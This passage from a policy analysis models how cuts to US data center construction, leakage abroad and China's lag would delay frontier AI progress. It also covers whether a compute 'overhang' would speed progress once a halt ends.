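*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, gives an example in which chips are hard to replace. It assumes an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of about 0.83. With compute fixed, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would then speed up software progress to at most about 30 times its current pace.

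That ceiling leaves room for an enormous acceleration without any new chips. But the ceiling is proportional to compute, so halving the chips of a developer near that limit would halve its rate of progress, however many AI researchers it ran.

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research, about five times faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses this figure in a critique of the group's policy proposals. By the same relationship, a developer with 28% less compute than planned would progress about 20% more slowly, so research planned to take 12 months would take about 15.

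These estimates widen the range for the half cut but don't clearly move its middle.

### A close follower

China's gap with the US could limit the global delay only in a full cut, by an amount that depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress.

Gan models a follower that starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by copying the leader's findings. Copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start, but there is less to copy as the gap closes. If the leader stops completely, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up. Applying the same two-to-one ratio to China's eight-month gap gives 16 months, slightly longer than the largest lag in the adjusted table.

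A leader that only slows down is even harder to pass. In Gan's calibration, an equally capable follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full pace. Three years into a steady full cut with no leakage, American developers would have about 31% of their planned compute. Pace depends on the square root of compute in this model, so they would still move at about 55% of their planned pace. Even a follower with a tenth of the leader's planned compute, closer to the position of some Chinese developers, would reach only about 32% of the leader's planned pace.

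Gan's 12-month catch-up time is a scenario assumption, not a measurement. The calibration also assumes that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's was expected to, which is generous to China. If Chinese progress didn't depend on the United States at all, the global delay could be no longer than China's lag behind the United States, about eight months. That would lower the top of the full-cut range by more than six months, but such independence seems unlikely given how much Chinese developers borrow from US ones.

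### Which assumptions matter most

The table's baseline is a steady 50% cut with 20% leakage and hiring as planned, which gives a capability lag of 2.9 months after three years. Each row changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | Range tested | Capability lag after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the US cut | Mild to full | 0.4–8.5 months |
| Type of cut | Steady or compounding | 2.9–5.8 |
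| Who absorbs the shortage | Two-thirds from customers, or two-thirds from research | 1.8–4.2 |
| How easily AI researchers replace chips | Easily or hardly at all | 1.8–3.5 |
| Leakage after three years | 40% or 5% | 2.1–3.6 |
| Planned growth in world compute | 3-fold or 1.5-fold a year | 2.9–4.3 |
| A close follower | Borrows from the US or advances alone | No change |

The delay depends far more on the size of the cut, which is mostly a political question, than on anything else. MacCarthy and Klaus cite one estimate that 41% of planned US capacity is in states backing a pause, and another that half of proposed additions are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny. Both figures are close to the 50% cut, but they count projects that restrictions might affect, some of which may still be built.

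The next factor is whether the cut compounds, which depends mostly on investors. Compounding matters more over time. In the example with no leakage, a compounding cut of one half causes the same lag as a steady one after the first year, twice as much after the third, and three times as much after the fifth.

Leakage has little effect on the half cut because other countries can't build fast enough in three years for the low and high estimates to differ much. It would matter more over a longer period or in a shallower cut.

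In the 1.5-fold case, longer waits for new sites and chip factories have already slowed growth, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts. Each month of lag therefore represents less progress.

Changing several assumptions at once gives a much wider range of delays. A steady half cut delays the frontier by less than a month if leakage is 40%, customers absorb most of the shortage and AI researchers can easily replace chips. A compounding half cut delays it by about 14 months if leakage is 5%, research absorbs most of the shortage and AI researchers can't replace chips. Both combinations are possible, but the longer delay requires several unfavorable assumptions to hold at once. Those assumptions are also in tension, since investors would have to pull back sharply while developers gave up research to keep customers and revenue.

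### What happens when a cut ends

When a halt ended, developers might have chips in storage, half-finished buildings and new methods they had never tried at full scale. AI policy researchers call this stored potential an "overhang". If developers could use it all at once, they might make the delayed progress very quickly.

*Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that rapid progress would follow a restriction only if it ended suddenly or companies found a way around it. Progress would also have to return to the level it would have reached without the restriction, rather than resume at its old rate from a lower level. AI Impacts thinks the outcome would fall somewhere between the two.

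After a one-year full halt with no leakage, the world would be seven months behind in compute. If builders then installed everything originally planned for later years, the lag would shrink to about two months after another year and to less than three weeks a year after that. If compute instead went back to tripling every year, the world would stay seven months behind.

Catching up gets harder the longer a halt lasts. After three years of a steady full cut, the world would be adding about 5 units of compute a year, while the original plan for the fourth year would be 54. Returning to plan would require builders to increase construction almost 11-fold in a single year. If they managed it, the world would make up ten months of its 13-month compute lag by getting 22 months' worth of compute growth in 12 months. After a steady half cut, returning to plan would be hard but less extreme, requiring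 a 4.7-fold increase instead of the threefold increase already planned.

Stored chips would help only if companies had data centers to put them in. Partly built campuses could open fairly soon after a moratorium ended, and companies could also prepare land, power and equipment if they knew the end date in advance. But most projects that never got permits would open about two years after the moratorium ended, and the lag could keep growing until then.

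AI Impacts considers a complete catch-up less realistic than it first appears, partly because researchers would have lost experience as well as chips during the halt. It argues that a very large training run goes better if the developer did one a tenth the size a year earlier. The developer would also have missed some of the revenue, new staff and faster research that more capable AI brings.

Most warnings about overhang concern a pause in research while chips keep accumulating, which is the opposite of a data center slowdown. Under the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China would pause software progress in about 2030 and keep adding compute. Forethought calculates that compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033. If the deal collapsed then, the intelligence explosion could be 25 times faster than without the pause.

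A construction halt creates much less potential for a sudden speedup when it ends. After a full cut sustained for three years, returning to the planned amount of compute would mean having about 3.3 times as many chips. Under the relationship Forethought uses between compute and progress, that would make progress about 2.3 times faster than during the halt, which is only the speed originally planned. Forethought favors pausing hardware before software partly for this reason, and notes that bringing more compute online later would take a while.

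Progress could still exceed its old path for a time once chips arrived, because the methods developers found during the shortage would become more valuable. But if the best methods work only at large scale, developers would have to find them after the halt, and progress would catch up more slowly.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also raises the concern that an ineffective pause can use up a leader's head start over its rivals. A three-year American halt might leave Chinese developers much closer than when it began. American companies would then have a strong reason to rush every stored chip and untested method into use, even if they had planned to restart gradually.
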